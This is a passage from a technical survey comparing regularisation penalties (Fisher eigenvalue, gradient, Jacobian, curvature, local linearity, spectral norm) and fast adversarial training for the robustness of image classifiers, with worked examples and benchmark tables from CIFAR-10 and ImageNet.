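| Training | 18 layers, clean | 18 layers, AutoAttack | 50 layers, clean | 50 layers, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD baseline of Wei and colleagues | 78.87% | 62.37% | 75.38% | 62.49% |
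| Signed eigenvector | 82.69% | 70.47% | 83.24% | 72.50% |
| Published $\ell_2$ networks | 88.67% | 67.68% | 90.83% | 69.24% |

Against the published networks, the advantage under AutoAttack shrinks from 8.1 points to 2.8 for the 18-layer network and from 10.0 to 3.3 for the 50-layer network. Clean accuracy is 6.0 and 7.6 points lower, respectively. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) supports the published figure for the smaller network. Its ResNet-18, trained with $\ell_2$ adversarial training at 0.5 and an additional regulariser, scored 67.38%.

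Details of training can produce differences of this size. The published 18-layer network comes from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), which found that stopping $\ell_2$ adversarial training early reduced the error under attack by 2.7 points, from 31.1% to 28.4%. The eigenvector method may still have a real advantage in $\ell_2$ robustness, but it is much smaller than the paper's own baselines suggest, and it comes with a loss of clean accuracy.

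On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the hybrid attack beat the eigenvector on all three ResNets, by between 0.1 and 1.1 points under AutoAttack. Wei and colleagues suggest two reasons. The more plausible one is that the network underfits this dataset. The other is that so many classes make the estimate of the Fisher matrix noisier, but their algorithm computes $F(x)$ exactly from the gradients of all the classes, so there is no sampling noise to increase.

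The paper reports no training times. Its complexity formula includes the decomposition of the small matrix but leaves out the $K$ backward passes for the class gradients. With those passes counted, the method probably saves no computation over PGD training.

### Comparing networks at the same confidence

Differences in confidence may explain why TRADES has such a high median. For a confident prediction with fixed gradients, $\lambda_{\max}$ is proportional to $e^{-g}$, where $g$ is the prediction's lead in logits, so reducing the lead by 0.7 doubles $\lambda_{\max}$. The divergence term in TRADES can encourage less confident predictions. Conversely, an extra lead of 1.6 logits would be enough to produce the fivefold difference between PGD training and the eigenvector method. Wei and colleagues do not report the leads, so we cannot tell from their medians whether a lower eigenvalue comes from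 smaller gradients or greater confidence.

A difference in confidence can even give the smaller eigenvalue to the network that is easier to fool. Suppose one linear model has $\|w\|_2 = 10$ and a lead of 5, and another has $\|w\|_2 = 20$ and a lead of 8. The second has an eigenvalue of 0.134, compared with 0.665 for the first, but its boundary is closer to the input, at a distance of 0.4 instead of 0.5.

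A fairer comparison would first divide each network's logits by a constant so that all the networks have the same average confidence on clean images. This rescaling changes no decisions and would remove the simplest way to get a low $\lambda_{\max}$. Without it, $\lambda_{\max}$ is useful for finding the vulnerable images within one network, but a lower average or median is not good evidence that one network is harder to fool than another.

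## How do gradient, Jacobian, curvature and weight-norm penalties compare?

Most other penalties on a classifier's sensitivity change one part of the formula for the input Fisher matrix, $F(x) = J^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)J$. Some replace the predicted probabilities with the correct label, some leave the probabilities out, and some compare the network at $x$ with the network at a point a finite distance away. These changes matter because a model can lower $\lambda_{\max}$ just by becoming more confident. In the two-class linear model with $\|w\|_2 = 10$, a logit lead of 5 and the boundary 0.5 away, tripling the logits lowered $\lambda_{\max}$ from 0.665 to 0.00028 without changing any decision. Tripling the logits can also test whether confidence alone lowers the other penalties.

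### The gradient of the loss

The oldest of these penalties is the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the input. Since the loss is $-\log p_y$, this is

$$\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2 = \|g_y\|_2^2$$

The trace of $F(x)$ averages $\|g_i\|_2^2$ over the classes, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. If all the weight is on the correct label, the trace becomes the gradient penalty. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced this penalty in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data and computed it by double backpropagation.

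In the two-class model the gradient penalty equals $(1-p)^2\|w\|_2^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. When the correct class leads by 5, the penalty is 0.0045, about 150 times smaller than $\lambda_{\max}$, and tripling the logits reduces it to less than $10^{-10}$. The penalty therefore falls even faster than $\lambda_{\max}$ as confidence in the correct class grows. If the wrong class leads by 5, the gradient penalty is 98.7, while $\lambda_{\max}$ is 0.665, the same as when the correct class leads by 5. In training, the gradient penalty acts mainly on images that the network gets wrong or is unsure about.

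The gradient penalty also adapts more easily than $\lambda_{\max}$ to $\ell_\infty$ budgets. Finding the worst $\ell_\infty$ perturbation for $F(x)$ means searching the corners of a box. With a single gradient, the attacker moves each input coordinate by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign, which raises the loss by about $\epsilon\|g_y\|_1$. The penalty therefore only needs the $\ell_1$ norm in place of the $\ell_2$ norm.

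The early evidence for robustness was weak. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, found that networks trained with the gradient penalty resisted adversarial examples made for other networks, but an attacker who knows the defended network would attack it directly. They also found that examples made for the penalised networks fooled all the other networks equally well.

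Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, ran a harder test. They avoided double backpropagation by computing the unit vector $d$ along the gradient, holding it constant, and penalising

$$\left( \frac{L(x+hd) - L(x)}{h} \right)^2$$

with $h = 0.01$. On CIFAR-10 this was about 50% faster than double backpropagation. It also uses the loss at a second point, so the penalty is sensitive to changes in the gradient over the distance $h$. They attacked 1,000 images with PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and two attacks that do not depend on local gradients, and kept the best result for each image. The budgets here are $\ell_\infty$, and the penalty uses the squared $\ell_1$ norm.

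| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.64% | 29.18% | 1.06% | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty | 90.98% | 81.53% | 41.31% | 5.2 |
| Seven-step PGD at 2/255 | 93.83% | 83.20% | 46.10% | 10.8 |
| Seven-step PGD at 8/255 | 83.67% | 77.14% | 53.98% | 12.1 |

Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as about five points more robust than the penalty. In their table, the better adversarially trained network leads by 1.7 points at 2/255 and by 12.7 at 8/255. Adversarial training at 2/255 beats the penalty on every measure in the table except time.

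They also explain why a small gradient is not sufficient. For a loss $\ell$ that is negative exactly when the prediction is correct, no perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can cause a mistake if

$$\frac{-\ell(x) - \omega(\epsilon)}{\|\nabla \ell(x)\|_*} \ge \epsilon$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the norm that matches the budget ($\ell_1$ for an $\ell_\infty$ budget) and $\omega(\epsilon)$ is the largest error that a linear approximation of the loss makes within distance $\epsilon$. Nobody can compute $\omega$ exactly for a large network, so Finlay and Oberman estimated it from samples. For the penalised network in the table, the resulting bound put the error at 8/255 at no more than 55.3%, but the attacks reached 58.7%. The sampling must have missed some sharp changes in the loss. On ImageNet their penalised ResNet-50 still had a 95.9% error at 8/255, even counting a prediction as correct if the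 right class was among the top five.

### Smooth activations make the gradient penalty work

The best result for a gradient penalty came five years later. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, fine-tuned a Swin Transformer, a vision transformer, on ImageNet with the loss

$$0.8\, L + 1.2\, \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\, \|\nabla_x L\|_1$$

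where $\epsilon = 4/255$ and $\sigma = 0.225$ converts the budget to the scale of the network's normalised inputs. The network never saw a perturbed image. Under AutoAttack at 4/255 it kept 51.58% accuracy, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training with three PGD steps. Clean accuracy was slightly higher, at 77.78% instead of 77.20%. A batch took 1.85 seconds with the penalty, 2.94 with adversarial training and 0.75 with ordinary training.

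Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the improvement over earlier work to the activation function. Swin Transformers use a smooth one, whereas most earlier tests used ReLU. To check this, they changed only the activation function in a ResNet-50 and trained each version both ways. GELU and SiLU are smooth curves that resemble ReLU. The AutoAttack budget is again 4/255.

| Activation | Gradient penalty, clean | Gradient penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
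|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

With ReLU, the network failed to learn to classify even clean images. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a hidden unit switches on or off, so a small change in the weights can change the penalty abruptly, and the penalty's derivative does not account for these jumps. The choice of activation hardly affects adversarial training, which uses the loss itself, and the loss has no jumps. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also needed an adaptive optimiser and a very low initial learning rate. Without either, training collapsed in the same way even on smooth networks.

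This result is strong evidence that penalising a gradient at clean images can produce real robustness, since it survives AutoAttack. Saturation is less of a danger to this result on ImageNet than it would be on CIFAR-10, because even a good ImageNet network is wrong or unsure about many images, and the penalty is large on those. Saturation did appear in one of the paper's measurements, on an ordinary ResNet-50. Ten-step PGD failed on 0.25% of images, and the average gradient norm on those images was 0.03, compared with about 3,000 on the rest. AutoAttack broke all the images on which PGD had failed.

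The gap to adversarial training grew with the perturbation budget, from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255, though the adversarially trained network had been trained only for 4/255. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 narrowed the gap at 4/255 by about a point but reduced clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

### Penalties on the direction or frequency of the gradient

Robust networks have smaller gradients than ordinary networks, and their gradients concentrate on the edges in an image, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to align its class gradients with the edges, without penalising their length, and it kept 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, though the gradients may also have shrunk as a side effect.

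In 2020, Chan and colleagues tried a similar idea, training a CIFAR-10 network so that its Jacobian resembled the input image. They reported 15.5% robust accuracy, but Croce and Hein reduced this to 0.26% with stronger attacks. *DeepDefense* (2025) aligns gradients with features at each layer, so it needs to be tested against similarly strong attacks.

Fourier penalties act on selected frequencies of the input gradient. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, proved that the Fourier transform of this gradient gives the network's sensitivity to each spatial frequency. The transform preserves length, so penalising every frequency equally is the same as penalising $\|g_y\|_2^2$. *Spectral Regularization as a Safety-Critical Inductive Bias*, a 2025 workshop paper, penalises only the high frequencies. On CIFAR-10 this more than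 doubled a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD with almost no loss of clean accuracy. But an ordinary network's accuracy under attack is near zero at the usual budget, so the doubled accuracy can still be very low. An attacker can also switch to low frequencies, which this method doesn't penalise.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) avoids input gradients by penalising changes in the final prediction using directions taken from the network's local linear map. Each update needs only one forward and one backward pass. The paper acknowledges the usual limitation of such methods, that the expansion describes a single linear piece of the network while PGD can cross into others.

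### Leaving out the probabilities

A Jacobian penalty replaces the middle factor of $F(x)$, $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, with the identity matrix and takes the trace:

$$\|J\|_F^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \|\nabla_x z_k\|_2^2$$

The largest eigenvalue of the middle factor is at most one half, so $\lambda_{\max} \le \frac{1}{2}\|J\|_F^2$. A small logit Jacobian therefore guarantees a small $\lambda_{\max}$ at any level of confidence, but a confident model can have a small $\lambda_{\max}$ even when its Jacobian is large. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* presents the probability weighting as the difference between its score and pure gradient measures, but in training this weighting lets a model lower the penalty by saturating.

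Saturation cannot lower the Jacobian penalty. If the two-class model has logits $z/2$ and $-z/2$, then $\|J\|_F^2 = \frac{1}{2}\|w\|_2^2 = 50$, and tripling the logits raises this to 450. A model can instead lower the penalty by shrinking its logits. Dividing them by 5 reduces the penalty from 50 to 2 without moving the boundary, but this is discouraged by the ordinary loss, which rises from 0.007 to 0.313. For a boundary at distance $r$, the penalty is $z^2/(2r^2)$, so at a fixed $z$ this model can lower it only by moving the boundary further away, as a defence should.

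Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, added the square root of this sum, taken over the training images, to the loss. They put the overhead at one extra backpropagation step per iteration, although the sum contains one gradient per class. Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, made the penalty cheaper with random projections. If $v$ is a random unit vector with $K$ entries, then

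$$\|J\|_F^2 = K\, \mathbb{E}_v \left\| \nabla_x (v \cdot z) \right\|_2^2$$

A single $v$ per update is enough in practice. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) restates the estimate without the factor $K$, which only changes the effective weight of the penalty. With one projection, an update involves the same steps as one for a gradient penalty with double backpropagation, so it should take about as long.

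*Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect robustness by showing that the ordinary loss plus a multiple of a Jacobian norm is approximately an upper bound on the loss under attack, for both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ budgets. For cross-entropy in $\ell_2$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits has length at most $\sqrt{2}$, so to first order a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ raises the loss by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon\,\|J\|_2$, where $\|J\|_2$ is the largest singular value of the Jacobian $J$. The bound is approximate because it ignores how the Jacobian changes between $x$ and $x+\delta$.

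Croce and Hein did not attack models trained with the methods of Jakubovitz and Giryes or of Hoffman and colleagues, so the robustness of those models under AutoAttack remains an open question.

### Adversarial training as an operator norm

The Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F$ includes all the singular values of the Jacobian, but the effect of a worst-case $\ell_2$ perturbation depends only on the largest. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) penalised the largest singular value directly, using power iteration at each training image. The square of this value is the top eigenvalue of $J^\top J$, the matrix obtained by removing the probability weighting from $F(x)$.

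They also proved that this penalty and adversarial training are equivalent under certain conditions. The $(p,q)$ operator norm of $J$ is the largest $\ell_q$ change in the logits that an input change of $\ell_p$ length 1 can cause, according to the linear approximation. For $p$ and $q$ equal to 1, 2 or $\infty$, PGD training amounts to penalising this norm if three things hold:

- The whole budget lies within the region where the ReLU network is linear.
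- The attack's step size goes to infinity, so that each step replaces the previous perturbation entirely.
- The attack maximises the $\ell_q$ distance between the clean and perturbed logits instead of the cross-entropy loss.

The last condition rules out adversarial training in its usual form. With cross-entropy, the gradient weights the logits by the prediction minus the label, so confidence affects the direction of the attack. The condition on the budget is less restrictive than it appears. Roth and colleagues measured how far their trained networks departed from linearity and found that the Jacobian was a good approximation up to the size of the training budget, even though the perturbations crossed many region boundaries. The approximation was much worse for an ordinary network.

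On CIFAR-10, they chose the penalty's weight so that clean accuracy matched adversarial training's. Robust accuracy then matched too, on both a seven-layer network and a much larger residual network. But they tested robustness with an attack of only ten steps, and the penalty took as much computation as PGD training, because each power-iteration step needs a forward and a backward pass. One of their two implementations penalises $\|z(x+\epsilon v) - z(x)\|_2^2$, where $v$ is the top singular vector, so it is adversarial training with a different loss.

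Roth and colleagues argued that a plain gradient penalty cannot protect against multi-step attacks, because a single gradient approximates the top singular vector of the Jacobian $J$ poorly. The AutoAttack results of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues contradict this for networks with smooth activations. One possible reason is that the top singular vector can point in a direction that changes the logits of very unlikely classes, which hardly matter to an attacker.

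### How the Hessian of the loss differs from $F(x)$

Curvature penalties use the Hessian of the loss, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the input. Differentiating the cross-entropy loss twice gives

$$\nabla_x^2 L = F(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - y_k)\, \nabla_x^2 z_k$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The Hessian is the Fisher matrix plus the curvature of the logits, weighted by the prediction error. The additional term depends on the correct label and can make some eigenvalues negative, which $F(x)$ never has.

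In a ReLU network the additional term is zero wherever the derivatives exist, so the Hessian equals $F(x)$. An exact curvature penalty is then a Fisher penalty, which a model can lower by saturating. Curvature methods avoid this by measuring curvature over a finite distance.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, started from the observation that adversarial training flattens the loss. After they fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples, the large eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian shrank, and simple attacks became almost as effective as complex ones. At a perturbation size of 4/255, the fine-tuned network kept 61.0% accuracy under a one-step attack and 56.9% under a 20-step attack, compared with 38.0% and 0.2% for the original network.

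They then tried to produce the same flattening directly. Their method, CURE (curvature regularisation), penalises

$$\left\| \nabla_x L(x + hu) - \nabla_x L(x) \right\|_2^2$$

where $u$ is the sign of the loss gradient scaled to length 1. For a very small $h$, this is about $h^2 \|F(x)u\|_2^2$ in a ReLU network. They chose this direction because the loss curves strongly along it. The cosine between the gradient and the Hessian's top eigenvector averaged 0.43 on an ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 for random vectors.

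The step $h$ was 1.5. If pixels run from 0 to 1, this changes each input value by about 7/255, nearly the whole test budget. The paper describes the pixels as running from 0 to 255, but then the step would change each value by only 0.03 of a grey level. The 0-to-1 range is more plausible, since Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues stress that they want to measure changes over larger distances.

Saturation does not lower a finite-step penalty if the step reaches the decision boundary. In the two-class model, the boundary is 0.5 away. With a step of $h = 0.5$, tripling the logits raises the CURE penalty from 24.3 to 225. With $h = 0.25$, tripling them lowers it from 0.48 to 0.0003, but the image is safe from perturbations of that size.

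Their theory has the same limitation as $\lambda_{\max}$. Their upper and lower bounds on the distance to the boundary both shrink as the Hessian's largest eigenvalue grows, but they assume that the loss is exactly quadratic. In the two-class model, the bounds both equal 1.34, nearly three times the true distance.

CURE needs two backward passes to compute the penalty, plus double backpropagation to differentiate it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran it for only 20 epochs on an already trained network. A wide residual network trained this way kept 41.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, and 41.1% under 100 steps. A gradient-free attack was weaker, leaving 44.5%, so there was no sign of gradient masking. Under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein measured 38.50% for this network and 33.70% for a ResNet-18. Both are modestly robust, but less so than Mądry and colleagues' network, which reached 44.04%.

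### Local linearity and its link to TRADES

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, searched for the point within the budget where a linear approximation of the loss is worst:

$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left| L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta^\top \nabla_x L(x) \right|$$

Their local linearity regulariser (LLR) penalises a weighted sum of $\gamma$ and $|\delta^\top \nabla_x L(x)|$, with $\delta$ taken from this search. The loss at any point in the budget exceeds the clean loss by at most $\gamma$ plus the size of the first-order change, so keeping both small limits how much an attack can raise the loss.

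This penalty is closely related to the divergence term in TRADES. Let $r_k$ be the part of the change in logit $k$ that the gradients at $x$ do not predict. Expanding the losses and the divergence in terms of the logits gives an exact identity:

$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta^\top \nabla_x L(x) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left( p(x) \,\|\, p(x+\delta) \right) + \sum_{k} (p_k - y_k)\, r_k$$

If the logits are linear over the budget, every $r_k$ is zero and $\gamma$ equals the largest KL divergence within the budget. For a very small budget, it is then the largest value of $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top F(x)\,\delta$ over an $\ell_\infty$ box. LLR is in effect a Fisher penalty that uses the right norm and a finite distance. Qin and colleagues note part of this connection in an appendix. They use the Fisher matrix to show that, apart from an approximation error, a small $\gamma$ forces the gradient term to be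 small as well:

$$|\delta^\top \nabla_x L(x)| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\gamma}{p_y}}$$

This follows because $p_y g_y g_y^\top$ is one of the terms that add up to $F(x)$, so $p_y(g_y^\top\delta)^2$ cannot exceed $\delta^\top F(x)\,\delta$.

LLR still runs a gradient search at every update, but the search can be short. When Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on one-step or two-step adversarial examples, the networks' loss surfaces became jagged and the strongest attack reduced accuracy to 0%. With two steps of LLR, accuracy under that attack was 44.50%. Training can make a short attack fail by making the loss more curved, and LLR penalises that curvature.

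The comparison used the same wide residual network for all four methods, with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, as the activation. The strong attack tries every wrong class in turn. All results are for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation size of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Weak 20-step attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | 84.45% | 49.41% | 45.51% |
| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 57.94% | 49.79% |
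| TRADES | 88.11% | 53.03% | 50.53% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 56.44% | 52.81% |

Croce and Hein tested 49 models with AutoAttack, and only the LLR network's robust accuracy, 52.84%, did not fall below the published figure. The LLR network's lead over adversarial training is less certain, because Croce and Hein measured 53.42% for a network from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that was trained with ordinary PGD and early stopping.

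On ImageNet at 4/255, a ResNet-152 trained with two-step LLR kept 47.0% accuracy, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on 128 Google TPU cores. This fivefold speed-up is relative to an unusually long attack. Thirty-step training takes about 31 times as much computation as ordinary training, so LLR takes about six times as much, which is more than training with the three-step attack that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used. At 16/255, both methods kept less than 8% accuracy.

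### Bounding every input through the weights

All the penalties so far depend on the training images. Yuichi Yoshida and Takeru Miyato proposed one in 2017 that depends only on the weights. If layer $\ell$ multiplies its input by the matrix $W_\ell$, and $\sigma(W_\ell)$ is the largest singular value of that matrix, they add

$$\frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_\ell \sigma(W_\ell)^2$$

to the loss, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, so at every $x$ the largest singular value of $J$ is at most the product of the $\sigma(W_\ell)$. Its square, divided by 2, is an upper bound on $\lambda_{\max}$. One power step per layer and update is usually enough, and it involves no images, so the penalty adds very little to training time. Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues also proposed in 2017, pursue the same aim by keeping the rows of each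 weight matrix nearly orthonormal. Each layer's largest singular value then stays close to 1.

A two-layer network shows how loose the bound can be. Let the logits be $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x)$ with

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each matrix has a largest singular value of 10, so the bound on $\|J\|_2$ is 100. But the first layer stretches one direction and the second layer stretches the other, so when both hidden units are active, $J = W_2 W_1$ is 10 times the identity matrix, whose largest singular value is 10. The bound on $\lambda_{\max}$ is 5,000, but the true value never exceeds 50.

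The bound does guarantee, for every input, that a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ changes the lead of one class over another by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon$ times the bound on $\|J\|_2$. For an image with a lead of 5, the bound of 100 guarantees safety only up to $\epsilon = 0.035$, while the true value of 10 would guarantee it up to 0.35.

Training can also lower this penalty without changing the output of a ReLU network, by multiplying the weights into a hidden unit by a positive constant and dividing the weights out of it by the same constant. Here, this can turn both matrices into $\sqrt{10}$ times the identity, which lowers the penalty from $100\lambda$ to $10\lambda$ and makes the bound exact. In a deep network, such rescaling cannot make the bound exact, because the directions that one layer stretches most are not usually the ones the next layer stretches most. If each of 20 layers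 doubled the overestimate, the bound would be about a million times too large.

Roth and colleagues tested the weight penalty alongside their own on CIFAR-10. The weight penalty had almost no effect on the Jacobian's singular values at test images and added little robustness. Using ten power-iteration steps per update instead of one made no difference. They point out that a good classifier should change sharply between classes and stay flat around the data, so a bound over all inputs penalises the sharp changes that classification needs.

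### Methods based on Fisher geometry

Two other approaches keep the Fisher metric but do not simply minimise $\lambda_{\max}$. *Adversarial Robustness with Partial Isometry* (Shi-Garrier et al., 2024) constrains the Jacobian at the training images and needs no attack. A partial isometry maps some directions to zero and preserves length in all the others. Up to a scaling factor, this makes all the non-zero eigenvalues of $F(x)$ equal, so no direction is much more sensitive than the rest. For a given trace, this gives the smallest possible $\lambda_{\max}$. Fixing the scale also discourages saturation, because eigenvalues far below the target violate the constraint too. But the constraint applies only at the training images, so it does not control the model's behaviour further away.

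Picot and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, measure the change in the prediction over a finite distance. Their method, FIRE, replaces the KL divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions with a penalty based on the Fisher-Rao distance, the length of the shortest path between two distributions under the Fisher metric. For class probabilities $p$ and $q$, this is

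$$d(p, q) = 2 \arccos \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$$

For a small perturbation, $d^2$ is about $\delta^\top F(x)\,\delta$, twice the KL divergence. At larger distances the two differ, because $d$ cannot exceed $\pi$ while the KL divergence has no upper limit. In the two-class model, moving to the boundary gives $d^2 = 1.98$, and tripling the logits raises this to 2.46, so greater confidence does not lower $d^2$ either.

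Picot and colleagues found that FIRE improved robust accuracy by up to about 2% over the KL penalty on standard benchmarks. The gain is small, as one would expect, because the two measures agree to second order. FIRE also needs an attack to produce the perturbed images, so it takes about as much computation as TRADES.

### The penalties side by side

The second column of the table shows the result of the tripling test on a confident, correctly classified input. Computation is relative to ordinary training. The last column gives accuracy under the strongest reported attack, with the accuracy of adversarial training in brackets where there is a direct comparison.

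| Penalty | Does tripling the logits lower it? | Computation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_{\max}$ of $F(x)$ | Yes | About 4 times, with one power step | No direct test |
| Loss gradient, ReLU | Yes | 2.5 times | CIFAR-10 at 8/255, four attacks: 41.3% (54.0%) |
| Loss gradient, smooth activation | Yes | 2.5 times | ImageNet at 4/255, AutoAttack: 51.6% (56.1%) |
| Jacobian, Frobenius norm | No | About 2.5 times, with one projection | No AutoAttack figure |
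| Jacobian, largest singular value | No | Same as PGD training | Equal to adversarial training under ten-step PGD |
| CURE | Only if the boundary is beyond the step | Two extra backward passes and double backpropagation, for 20 epochs | CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AutoAttack: 38.5% (44.0%) |
| LLR | Only if the boundary is beyond the budget | About 6 times, with two steps | CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AutoAttack: 52.8% (44.0% to 53.4%) |
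| Weight spectral norms | No | Slightly more than 1 | Little gain under ten-step PGD |
| Partial isometry | No, if the scale is fixed | No attack, but needs the Jacobian | No AutoAttack figure |
| FIRE | Only if the boundary is beyond the budget | Same as TRADES | Up to about 2% above the KL penalty |

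## What does cheap adversarial training offer for the same money?

Single-step adversarial training takes two backward passes per update, fewer than any penalty that measures $\lambda_{\max}$ itself. On CIFAR-10 it can reach about nine tenths of the robust accuracy of ten-step training. However, training sometimes collapses and leaves the network with no robustness to multi-step attacks. This happens because the attack relies on a local approximation, as a Fisher penalty does.

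### Reusing the backward pass

In ordinary adversarial training, the backward passes that build the attack do not change the weights. In "free" adversarial training, Shafahi and colleagues use every backward pass for both purposes. A backward pass for the weights already computes nearly everything needed for the gradient with respect to the image, so extending it to the input layer costs almost nothing:

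```
delta = 0
for each batch, m times in a row:
    g_w, g_x = gradients of L(x + delta)       # one backward pass
    weights = weights - learning_rate * g_w
    delta = clip(delta + eps * sign(g_x), -eps, eps)
```

Dividing the number of epochs (passes over the dataset) by $m$ keeps the total number of forward-backward passes the same as in ordinary training. The perturbation is always one weight update out of date, and each new batch starts from the perturbation left over from the previous batch.

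With $m = 8$ replays, training on CIFAR-10 took 785 minutes, about as long as ordinary training and a seventh as long as training with the seven-step attack. Accuracy under a 20-step attack with ten restarts was 46.33%, compared with 45.53% for the seven-step network, but clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower than that network's. With $m = 2$, robust accuracy was only 33.41%, so the replays substitute for attack steps.

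### One step from a random start

Wong and colleagues went back to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, and changed its starting point:

```
delta = random, uniform in [-eps, eps]
g_x = gradient of L(x + delta) for the input         # one backward pass
delta = clip(delta + alpha * sign(g_x), -eps, eps)
update the weights on L(x + delta)                   # one backward pass
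```

The start and the step size $\alpha$ matter a great deal. These are their CIFAR-10 results for a budget of 8/255, under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts:

| Start | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Wong and colleagues reached 45% in 6.3 minutes on one graphics processor, which is usually compared with the 80 hours of the original seven-step training. Most of that speed-up came not from the attack but from half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which cut the number of epochs from about 200 to 15. With the same two changes, seven-step training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes and free training in 17.4.

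An epoch took 13.1 seconds with free training, 25.4 seconds with single-step training and 104.9 seconds with seven-step training. The ratio of these times, 1 to 1.9 to 8.0, almost exactly matches the methods' pass counts of 1, 2 and 8.

Single-step training does lose some robustness. Seven-step training reached 50.69% under the same attack after 69 minutes, 4.6 points more than the best single-step network in the table. But the remaining robustness is real. Wong and colleagues tested small MNIST networks with an exact verification method, which proves that no perturbation within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 can succeed. The method certified 96.8% of images for single-step training and 96.7% for PGD training. On CIFAR-10, the single-step network scores 43.21% under AutoAttack, according to *Auto-ART* (2026).

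On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 took 12 hours to train on four graphics processors. Its accuracy was 43.4% under PGD attacks at 2/255 and 30.2% at 4/255. Free adversarial training took 52 hours and reached 43.3% and 31.1%.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The two rows with 0.00% are examples of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. The network is robust to PGD for much of training, then loses all of that robustness within about an epoch while staying robust to the one-step attack used to train it.

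*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) follows one such run on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the one-step attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone watching only the training loss would think the defence had suddenly improved sharply.

The explanation starts with the one-step attack's assumption that the loss is linear over the whole budget. If it is, the worst perturbation is exactly $\epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))$, and further steps could not improve on it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this assumption by measuring the cosine between the loss gradients at $x$ and at a random point in the budget, which is 1 for a linear loss. The cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse, so by then the gradient at $x$ contained almost no information about the gradient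 elsewhere in the budget.

A network can exploit this. Suppose that along the attack direction the lead of the correct class is

$$z(t) = 3 - 16t + 16t^2$$

where $t$ is the fraction of the budget used. At $t = 0$ the slope is $-16$, so the linear approximation predicts a lead of $-13$ at the full budget. The attack therefore goes to $t = 1$, where the lead is actually 3, the same as on the clean image. Training on that point finds nothing to correct. But at $t = 0.5$ the lead is $-1$ and the image is misclassified.

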